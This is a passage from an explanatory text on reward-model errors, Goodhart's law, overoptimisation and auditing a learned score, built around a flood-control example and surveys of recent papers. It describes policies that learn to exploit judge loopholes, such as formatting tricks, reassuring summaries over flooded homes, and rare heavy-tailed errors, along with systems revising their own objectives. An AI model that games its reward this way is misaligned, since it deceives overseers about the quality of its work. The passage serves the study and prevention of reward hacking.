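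Kou and Xie (2026), in *A Natural Fuzzy Order on Fuzzy Numbers*, note that partial orders leave some pairs unranked, while methods that reduce each fuzzy number to a single value discard information about its spread and shape. They propose making the ranking a matter of degree. Their method compares the rising sides of the two triangles, then the falling sides, and finds the point where the claim "X is no larger than Y" fails most badly. For these triangles that point is 14, where X has a degree of 0.8 and Y has reached zero. Under one standard rule for fuzzy implication (Łukasiewicz's), the claim is therefore true to degree 0.2. The reverse claim fails equally badly at 8, so it is also true to degree 0.2. Under another standard rule (Gödel's), both degrees are zero. The method gives more information than a single number would, but here it doesn't rank either X or Y above the other.

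The methods differ in how much weight they give to the far end of the range. A city that can repair moderate damage but could not survive a harm of 30 has reason to prefer Y, while one that cares about the typical case has reason to prefer X. The two triangles do not determine how much weight is right. If the ranges described ignorance about a future flood, the city could replace them with probabilities and compare average harms. But degrees of membership are not probabilities, so this reasoning does not justify using the centroid.

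### Acting without a complete ranking

A common reply is that an agent has to do something, so it ranks its options anyway. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies a version of this argument to systems that keep several scores and discard an option only if it is worse than another on every score. Many options usually remain, so the system still has to choose among them. Spizzirri argues that it must then use a hidden weighting of the values, choose arbitrarily, or leave each decision to a human, which is impractical on a large scale.

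This is correct about the moment of action, but picking an option doesn't commit anyone to a ranking. The judge who tosses a coin between D and E would also toss one between D+ and E, whereas if she thought D and E equal, she would choose D+. An agent can also search for other options or ask for help before it acts, but only if it recognises that the choice is hard.

Wang argues that current systems can't recognize a real dilemma. A system that gives each option a single score always ranks one above the other or treats them as equal. Calling a choice a dilemma whenever neither option beats the other on every value would flag far too many choices. If enjoying cake were one of the values, the choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would count as a dilemma. A policy's probabilities don't identify dilemmas either, because an even split between two gate settings can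 also reflect ignorance or indifference. A language model may describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as a prediction of what people would say.

Wang's proposal starts from an account of incomparability by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one. The system would contain several reward models, each with a slightly different but defensible set of weights. If they all favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they conflict, the choice is hard. Suppose plan D scores 8 for homes and 4 for heritage, plan E scores 4 and 8, and rescuing the archive adds 0.2 to D's heritage score:

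| Weight on homes | Plan D | Plan D+ | Plan E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.80 | 5.91 | 6.20 |
| 0.55 | 6.20 | 6.29 | 5.80 |
| 0.65 | 6.60 | 6.67 | 5.40 |

All three models rank D+ above D. They disagree about whether D or E is better, and each model's answer stays the same when D+ replaces D. Together they reproduce the judge's answers to the small-improvement test, which no single score can do. If D's heritage score were raised by a full point, all three models would rank the improved version above E.

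Wang proposes this as a concept and has not tested it. Somebody still has to decide which weights are defensible. If the lowest acceptable weight on homes were 0.51 instead of 0.45, the models would agree on D and the dilemma would disappear. Models trained on human judgements may also disagree because their training data included too few relevant cases. More data should reduce that kind of disagreement but not the kind caused by designers choosing different weights, so engineers would need to distinguish the two.

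Wang sees three ways for the system to handle a choice it has flagged as hard. It can hand the choice to a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference, as people sometimes do after long reflection. Handing the choice to a person is dangerous when there is no time to wait, as in a moving car. Wang leaves open whether anyone should build a system that revises its own objectives, since it might change them in ways people would not accept.

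But some hard choices can be settled in advance. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, discarded any that were worse than another policy on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. The city could likewise run its reward models on simulated storms during the summer and, before the river rises, ask the council to decide the cases where the models conflict.

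## Why optimising a nearly right score can end badly

Even when the river city's reward models agree about a storm, they may all be slightly wrong. A policy trained on a slightly wrong score often behaves only slightly wrongly, but it can behave much worse, because training favours high scores whether they come from real value or from errors.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with three possible answers, and the example works equally well with flood plans. A starting policy almost always chooses plan F or plan G. The reward is 60 per cent true value and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature that only plan H has. With invented true values, the figures are:

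| Plan | Starting probability | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| G | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| H | 2% | 0.3 | 0.58 |

Across the starting policy's choices, the reward correlates with true value at 0.82, so it looks trustworthy. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty gives each plan a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the plan's reward and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ at 0.05, plan F mostly replaces plan G, and the average true value rises from 0.74 to 0.84. Lowering λ to 0.005 makes the policy choose plan H 99 per cent of the time, and the average falls to 0.30.

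### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms:

- *Regressional:* choosing the highest score also favours the most flattering error, so the winning plan is usually worse than its score suggests.
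- *Extremal:* very high scores may occur only in conditions where the usual relationship breaks down, such as a flood too deep for the river gauges.
- *Causal:* acting on the measure may not affect the goal, as when someone lowers a gauge's reading by moving it uphill.
- *Adversarial:* someone with other goals exploits the measure, as when a landowner puts a tenant in a barn so that the barriers will protect the surrounding fields.

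How much damage to expect depends on the kind of error in the score, and several theorems deal with particular kinds.

### Features that the score leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study scores that leave out some of what people want. They describe the world by several features, such as the safety of each district, and assume that people want more of every feature but that limited resources eventually force trade-offs. The score counts only some of these features.

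If optimisation settles on a final state, every feature the score omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce that feature a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that the score includes. In one example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Users benefit at first, but later the losses in the diversity of content and the community's well-being outweigh the gains.

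Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the score eventually pushes true value below any given level. The first, called compactness, is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or makes the world bad. The second is that some feature the score ignores can fall low enough to bring true value down that far.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that these conditions don't quite capture the problem. In Neth's example, the world has two features, x and y, which here can stand for the safety of the city centre and of the eastern district. True value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources allow any state in which

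2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

In the best state, x and y are each about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A score that counts only x is highest when y is zero and x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25.

Suppose the city starts at (3, 3), with a true value of 6. If the system first raises x as far as it can without lowering y, x reaches 3.58 and true value rises to 6.58. After that, every gain in x lowers y. At (4, 2), true value is back to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a point lowers y from 2 to 0, which leaves the city with a true value of 4.25.

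If the city starts at (2, 2) instead, its value is 4, and the same optimisation raises it to 4.25. Compactness holds here too, but y cannot fall far enough for the system to do net harm. Compactness is also too strict, because it rules out any measure of value that has a floor. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. This violates compactness without changing which states are better, and optimising x still leads to the same bad corner.

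Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps some ignored feature above its minimum, so optimising the score cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the score then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The city at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the city at (2, 2) doesn't. A score that ignores the eastern district may therefore help a badly protected city but harm a well-protected one.

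Both results describe only where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. They also concern scores that ignore a feature, whereas a learned reward may include every feature but weight some wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They look at states in which no feature can rise without another falling. When the features are bounded, any such state is the best one according to some score that rises with every feature people care about, however little people value the state itself. In one of their examples, a restaurant system scored on both meals served and customer satisfaction ends up serving as many meals as possible to completely dissatisfied customers.

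Neth's two-feature city shows how much the weights matter. If the score is w times x, plus y, optimising it gives:

| Weight w on the centre | Final state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
| 2 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | 6.00 |
| 20 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

Doubling the centre's weight loses the city less than 3 per cent of the best achievable value. A weight of 20 has the same effect as leaving out the eastern district. Small errors do little harm here because each further gain for the centre takes more from the east than the last. Not every problem has this property.

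### One wrong value

A score can also be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction where a system controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning one train wastes time, and turning both causes a crash.

| Trains that turn | Value to people | Value to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
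| Train 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Train 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system has the right value for three of the four states, but a strong optimiser will still crash the trains. Even with moderate optimisation (λ = 0.1 in the formula used for plans F, G and H), a policy that starts with equal probabilities chooses the crash 70 per cent of the time.

Cross and colleagues call a score catastrophic if strong enough optimisation of it always drives true value to its minimum. If there are finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, some catastrophic score will pass any test that allows a score to be wrong about even one state. For example, ten flood gates, each either open or closed, have 1,024 possible settings, so a reward model could be right about 99.9 per cent of them and still give the worst one the highest score. If people do regard some states as perfect,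 the test can allow more errors, because a catastrophic score has to be wrong about all of those states and at least one other.

The result is stronger when states vary continuously. Suppose a test limits how often the score may differ from true value by more than some tolerance. However strict the test, a catastrophic score can pass it. The proof adds a very thin spike to the correct score at the worst state. Random test cases will almost never hit the spike, but a strong optimiser will find it.

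Cross and colleagues admit that this shows only that catastrophic scores exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They describe the score with the spike as "not particularly natural" and expect most natural scores that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible score. One could assume that simpler scores are more likely, but how simple a score is depends on the language used to describe it, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners.

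Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, say something about average results, at the price of a strong assumption. They treat people's true values and the environment as random, and ask how much information a score must contain about those values if a highly capable system is to optimise it safely. The answer is at least

D / p bits.

Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. D grows with the gap between the level of value that counts as safe and the level that comes from optimising an arbitrary reward. If those levels are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits, and if p is one in a million, the score needs at least 2.3 million bits. A judge's choice between two storms provides at most one bit, so the city would need at least 2.3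 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect real tasks to need vastly more, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the score would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learned that flooding one street is bad would learn nothing about flooding the next. But reward models are useful because values have patterns. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous, but their argument assumes that if any outcome in a group is attainable, all of them are. The bound therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate for flood control.

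### How large the errors can get

The spike in the railway example is a single huge error, and some kinds of error make such extremes much more common than others. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. They ask whether the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy keeps the error under control. The penalty is based on the KL divergence,

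KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × ln( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) ),

where Q is the starting policy's distribution of outcomes and P is the trained policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours outcomes that the starting policy rarely produced.

The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as a bell curve, they become rarer at least exponentially fast. In a *heavy-tailed* one, they become rarer more slowly than that. Suppose a policy starts producing outcomes with errors above some threshold t, with a total probability of 10/t. This raises the average reward by about 10 or more whatever t is, but the penalty depends on the tail:

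| Threshold t | New probability of such errors | KL divergence, heavy tail (1/t³) | KL divergence, light tail (e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the reward's error has a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same average reward for almost no penalty by making more extreme errors less often. Since it behaves like the starting policy nearly all the time, its average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can rise without limit in this way while the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero. Training may not find such policies, however.

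If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the outlook is much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that when true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. They find the same contrast when a system picks at random among outcomes that score above a threshold. A very high score usually reflects some real value if the error is light-tailed, but if the error is heavy-tailed, the score usually reflects one enormous error and the outcomes picked are no better than average.

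To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would score very highly. A chatbot that produced the best string they found in 1 per cent of its responses would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

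*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in experiments that true value does fall under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because the independence assumption fails. They describe a reward model that is right on average at every level of true value but makes errors only about mediocre outcomes. The highest scores then go to mediocre outcomes that the model overrates, so selecting for ever higher scores stops producing better outcomes.

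Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the effect of dependence when true value and error both follow bell curves. At high scores, each extra point of score brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of true value, where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the gain is 0.8 points. The gain is always positive if true value varies more than the error does. But with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that the model tends to overrate worse outcomes, the formula gives −0.25, and raising the score lowers true value.

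Heavy tails can also make optimisation harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than true value's, the score and true value are negatively correlated among the highest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true value, and optimising the score drives true value to its minimum.

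### Why accuracy in training is not enough

Engineers normally measure a reward model's error on cases like those it was trained on. A low error on those cases gives some protection if the policy doesn't change much. If training the policy makes no outcome more than C times as likely as it was in the test data, the average size of the error can grow by at most a factor of C. In the opening example, plan H went from 2 per cent to 99 per cent, so C was about 50. This limit doesn't apply to outcomes that the test data never included, which is why a strict test could miss the spike.

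Learning a reward first and optimising it afterwards also poses a difficulty. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study systems that generate several answers, each either good or bad, and pick one. One of their examples can be restated as a flood gate with nine possible openings. In each storm, openings are safe up to some limit and unsafe beyond it. The limit is equally likely to be any of the eight narrowest openings, and past storms don't help predict it.

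In a new storm, the starting policy proposes the widest safe opening and the next wider one. A reward model that marks openings as safe up to a guessed limit can separate the two only if the guess is exactly right, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it gives both the same label, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Anyone who compares the two proposals can choose easily, because at least one is safe and so the narrower one must be.

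Hanneke and colleagues therefore train a model to compare answers directly, use it to compare every pair, and pick the answer with the most wins, much like the Copeland rule for combining votes. Suppose the model judges correctly whenever one answer is good and the other bad. Each good answer then beats every bad one, while a bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so the winner must be good. They prove exactly which kinds of reward this method can handle.

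The failure applies to rewards that only label answers good or bad. Optimising a numerical score that fell as the gate opened wider would also lead to the safe opening, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether numerical scores would work in general. Their example is therefore a stronger warning about pass-or-fail rewards than about Bradley-Terry scores.

### When a learned score is safe to optimise

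The simplest guarantee requires the score to be nearly right about every outcome the policy can bring about. If no error is larger than e, the outcome with the highest score is at most 2e worse than the best one, since the score can be at most e too high for the first and e too low for the second. This holds however hard the system optimises. But checking that every error is this small is difficult even for the barriers, because ten gates that can each open or close every hour allow more than 10⁷² plans for a single day.

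If engineers can check only typical cases, the policy has to stay close to them. Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation can be useful even when a score contains very little information. As long as some default policies turn out better than others, there is a score and a level of optimisation pressure that do better on average than no optimisation. The theorem doesn't specify that level. Methods such as early stopping and quantilisers (systems that choose at random among the better options) are meant to manage this problem.

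Features missing from the score need separate protection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation is safe if the system holds every ignored feature at its present level and the score correctly values the rest. That would rule out closing the main barrier, because closing it always pushes some water east. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the score so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system wastes nothing and people replace the score often enough to keep up with the system's changes to the world. Neth objects that this requires measuring the missing features, which people left out because they were hard to measure.

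Extreme errors are easier to limit, because designers can cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but that a cap can create a new error if real gains and losses are sometimes enormous. A trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. For flood control, designers could cap only the top of the scale, since no outcome is better than one in which nobody comes to harm. That would keep a thousand deaths worse than one, but it wouldn't stop the reward model from mistaking a disaster for a perfect outcome. In the railway example, every value was already between 0 and 1.

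## Auditing the score before training on it

Before the river city trains a policy on its reward model, engineers can look for errors of this kind. They first check how well the model predicts judgements it wasn't trained on, then test it on unfamiliar cases and on cases that even experts find hard to judge. Finally, they estimate which of the remaining errors the policy would exploit.

### Step 1: accuracy on familiar judgements

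The simplest test is the reward model's accuracy on comparisons withheld from training. Public benchmarks measure the same thing for general-purpose models. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used three of them to test judge models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference | Correct choices with wrong reasons (HelpSteer3) |
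|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 79.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 76.0 | 92.6 | 64.7 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 92.0 | 62.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | 40.0 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 | 59.0 |

These models all date from 2025, and the best of them leave little room for improvement on this version of RewardBench 2. The original benchmark is harder because a judge must pick the one good answer out of four, whereas Lai and colleagues split each question into three pairs. A judge that gets 92 per cent of pairs right would find the good answer among four only about 78 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The lower scores on the other two benchmarks are probably partly due to disagreement among the raters, which limits any judge's accuracy.

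Flood control needs a judge that can assess actions, and some benchmarks test this ability too. *OSReward* (2026) had 27 judge models read records of AI agents using computers and decide whether each agent had completed its task. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked ahead of GPT-5.5.

A judge's good benchmark score is weak evidence that training on it will produce a good policy. The last two judges in the table, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are almost equally accurate, and Lai and colleagues used each to train the same small language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of science, coding and general ability, while the one trained on RRM-32B collapsed.

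Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A policy trained on that judge could learn to write bullet points instead of sympathy. Across several judges, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policies. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96.

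Those figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73 to 76 per cent, and a measure that hardly varies can't predict much. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and checked the other models against them, so its own low error rate is no surprise. Still, two judges with the same accuracy produced very different policies.

Other comparisons also find only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the results of training on it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by benchmark score and by the performance of policies trained on them. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.03 and 0.14 for two comparison benchmarks and 0.37 for the paper's own. Benchmarks sometimes better predict the results of *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates several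 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.63 for RewardBench 2 and 0.70 for a benchmark made for counselling, although it judged the selected answers by their similarity to a counsellor's wording. Best-of-N may be easier to predict because the policy doesn't change, so the reward model keeps scoring the same kinds of answer.

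Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why counting errors is a poor guide. In the simplest case they analyse, training raises an answer's score inside the policy at a rate of

π(y) × ( r(y) − V ),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's current average reward. Suppose a disastrous flood plan has a probability of 2 per cent and a reward 0.3 above the average, while a mediocre plan has a probability of 40 per cent and a reward 0.1 above it. The push towards the disaster is 0.006 and the push towards the mediocre plan is 0.04, nearly seven times as strong.

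An error in the score does little harm at first if the policy hardly ever proposes the plan it affects. An error that leaves a bad plan's reward below the average is also usually harmless, because training still moves away from that plan. Scoring a common, mediocre plan too low can even speed up progress towards a better one, because training can otherwise stall on the mediocre plan for a long time.

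Shang and colleagues prove that errors in scoring improbable answers hardly matter over a fixed length of training, but the threshold for "improbable" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Their proofs assume a very simple policy and a single prompt. In experiments with real language models, they weighted each ranking error by the harm it could do in training. The weighted measure usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the relationship was sometimes still weak.

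Accuracy also ignores how large the gaps between scores are, though their size affects training. Engineers can test the gaps by checking whether the model is *calibrated*. For example, about 90 per cent of the choices to which the Bradley-Terry formula assigns 90 per cent confidence should be correct. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but not reliably enough for one test to replace the other.

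### Step 2: accuracy on unfamiliar cases

A randomly chosen set of held-out comparisons resembles the training data, so engineers have to make the test less familiar on purpose. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separate new questions from new sources of answers, which gives four test sets. For the barriers, these would be:

| | Plans from the planning program used in training | Plans from a different program |
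|---|---|---|
| Storms used in training | Familiar storms and plans | Only the plans are unfamiliar |
| New storms | Only the storms are unfamiliar | Both are unfamiliar |

The right-hand column matters most for training, because a policy that has trained for a while is in effect a new planning program. A reward model could do well on every new storm and still misjudge the kinds of plans the policy has learned to make. Most earlier evaluations of methods for preventing reward hacking used data that matched the reward model's training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested leading methods on data unlike the training data, the methods did not work well.

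The city could test the score on a new topic by leaving a whole type of storm, such as tidal surges, out of training and using it only for the audit. Engineers could test whether style affects the score by describing the same plan as a list and as a paragraph. The judge that rewarded bullet points would fail this second test even though it made the right choice in the original pair.

Length needs its own check, because longer answers are often better and a reward model can learn to favour length itself. Suppose the better plan has the longer description in 700 of 1,000 test pairs. A reward model that is right in 90 per cent of those pairs but only 50 per cent of the others has an overall accuracy of 78 per cent, even though it does no better than chance when the better plan has the shorter description. A policy could then raise its reward by padding its descriptions. Reporting accuracy separately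 for the two groups would reveal the problem.

If the judge is a language model, engineers should also rerun the scoring with a model from another company. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether assistants help beyond what the user asked for, originally used GPT-5.4 as its judge. On one part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 led the second-best model by 25.5 percentage points. The lead fell to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. All three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first, but GPT-5.4 may have favoured a style similar to its own. The two replacement judges agreed with GPT-5.4 on only about 60 to 65 per cent of individual verdicts. When they disagreed with it, they were stricter about as often as they were more lenient, so adjusting the pass mark would not have removed the disagreement.

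### Step 3: judgements that are hard for experts

Many decisions about protecting people depend on forecasts that nobody can check in time. AI safety research has the same problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge this research by asking them to predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human experts. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance.

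Getting usable answers from the experts was difficult. Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one. At first, the researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Overall agreement afterwards was 49 per cent, but it was 68 per cent where researchers said they were strongly confident. The benchmark keeps only pairs with strong confidence and a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, so even the experts' 77 per cent comes from unusually clear cases.

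Some of the disagreement came from researchers misreading the proposal (17 per cent of cases), which discussion can correct. Other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

The models had biases of their own. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. When given examples of the experts' choices, the models often judged proposals by whether they used techniques that particular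 researchers liked. This could help a model predict those researchers' choices without learning what makes a proposal good.

With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the pairs overlap because they draw on just 50 proposals. The experts spent only about six minutes on each proposal alone and four discussing it. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 per cent at the highest setting. It was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring one at a time.

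Some judgements are easier to check than others. A flood controller can learn from simulations which gate setting floods fewer homes, but not whether moving a district would be a good way to protect its people. Good results on the first kind of question are therefore no reason to trust a model's answers to the second.

### Step 4: which error the policy will exploit

The first three steps may turn up dozens of errors, too many to fix at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict which one a policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's *exposure* as

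exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers in each round of training, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect per round.

Suppose the barrier policy proposes 1,000 plans per round and a judge model approves or rejects each one. With invented rates, an audit might find:

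| Pattern | Share of plans | Wrongly approved | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends water just beyond the mapped area | 2% | 60% | 12 |
| Floods homes but has a reassuring summary | 0.5% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Keeps the barrier closed long after the storm | 6% | 5% | 3 |

The policy would probably learn to send water off the map first, even though the judge is worst at spotting reassuring summaries and the policy's most common fault is keeping the barrier closed. If the engineers fixed only the error that the judge wrongly approves at the highest rate, they would leave the off-map loophole open.

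Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems. The policy was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the judge compared each of its answers with a reference solution. They studied 14 patterns that judges are known to accept by mistake, such as answers that contain no mathematics or merely assert that they are correct. The policy hardly ever produced these by itself, so the researchers first trained it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They made three versions of the policy, rotating each pattern's share of the examples among 0.3, 1.2 and 4 per cent. This let them test the same flaw in a judge with policies that were more or less likely to use it.

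The main experiment used seven judges across 36 training runs, and the policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of those runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge wrongly accepted most often was exploited first in only six runs, and the pattern that the policy produced most often was exploited first in only two. In five runs, the first exploited pattern was neither the one most often wrongly accepted nor the one most often produced.

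The judges' general accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit them. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9 per cent accuracy in all three runs, but one with 93.3 per cent accuracy in only one. The rate of wrong acceptance separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones almost as well as exposure did, with a score of 0.94 compared with 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Exposure's main advantage was in predicting which loophole came first.

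Exposure also gave a rough estimate of when a pattern would become a problem. The first exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 undeserved rewards before exploitation became established. If the figure for the barriers were 400, sending water off the map would become a problem after about 33 rounds, or somewhat sooner because training makes the pattern more common.

In further tests, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Using only two patterns, which made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, they correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern and predicted which of the rest would be exploited first, and they were right three times. Blocking the pattern that would have been exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 rounds out of 300.

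Their one wrong prediction shows that the formula leaves out how often the judge accepts answers overall. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30 per cent of the time, but it also accepted 26 per cent of all the policy's answers. Answers using the pattern therefore scored only slightly above average, and the formula from Shang and colleagues implies that training would reinforce the pattern only weakly. If the barrier judge approved 30 per cent of all plans, keeping the barrier closed after a storm would score well below average, and training would discourage it despite its exposure of 3.

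For a similar reason, the policy exploited judges only on hard problems. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of its answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an undeserved reward had about 2.6 times the effect when most of the other answers had failed. The city should therefore pay special attention to severe storms in which few plans succeed.

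The evidence comes from one small policy, 300 rounds of training, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns the researchers already knew. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the preparatory examples, which is far from normal. Without planted patterns, the policy exploited no loopholes. Exposure also predicts only which loophole the policy exploits first. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern had replaced the first by the end of training because the judge accepted it more often.

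### What an audit of the score cannot show

The same score can be safe for one policy and unsafe for another. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the less accurate judge had the same flaws in all three of its runs on hard problems, but the policy exploited it only in the run where the planted amounts raised a pattern's exposure enough. No one could have predicted which run that would be by examining the judge alone.

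Sampling the starting policy helps, but a sample can miss rare behaviour. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 plans, it may still make up as much as 0.075 per cent of the policy's output. At 1,000 plans per round, a judge that always approved the pattern would give it up to 0.75 undeserved rewards per round. At that maximum rate, the total would reach 400 in about 530 rounds, even if the pattern never became more common. Engineers can calculate this exposure only for patterns they have thought to look for.

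The audit also uses the human judgements as its standard of correctness, so a harm that every rater overlooked never counts as an error. No test of the score can rule out goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy learns, for instance, to keep the central gauge low instead of protecting people.

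## What happens when a model is trained on the score

Once the river city trains its barrier policy on the audited reward model, the reward will almost certainly rise. The engineers need a second measure, not used in training, to find out whether the plans are improving too. In experiments, researchers use a *gold score*, a better and more expensive measure that stands in for true value. Typically both scores rise at first, and then the gold score falls while the reward keeps rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

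### The first measurements

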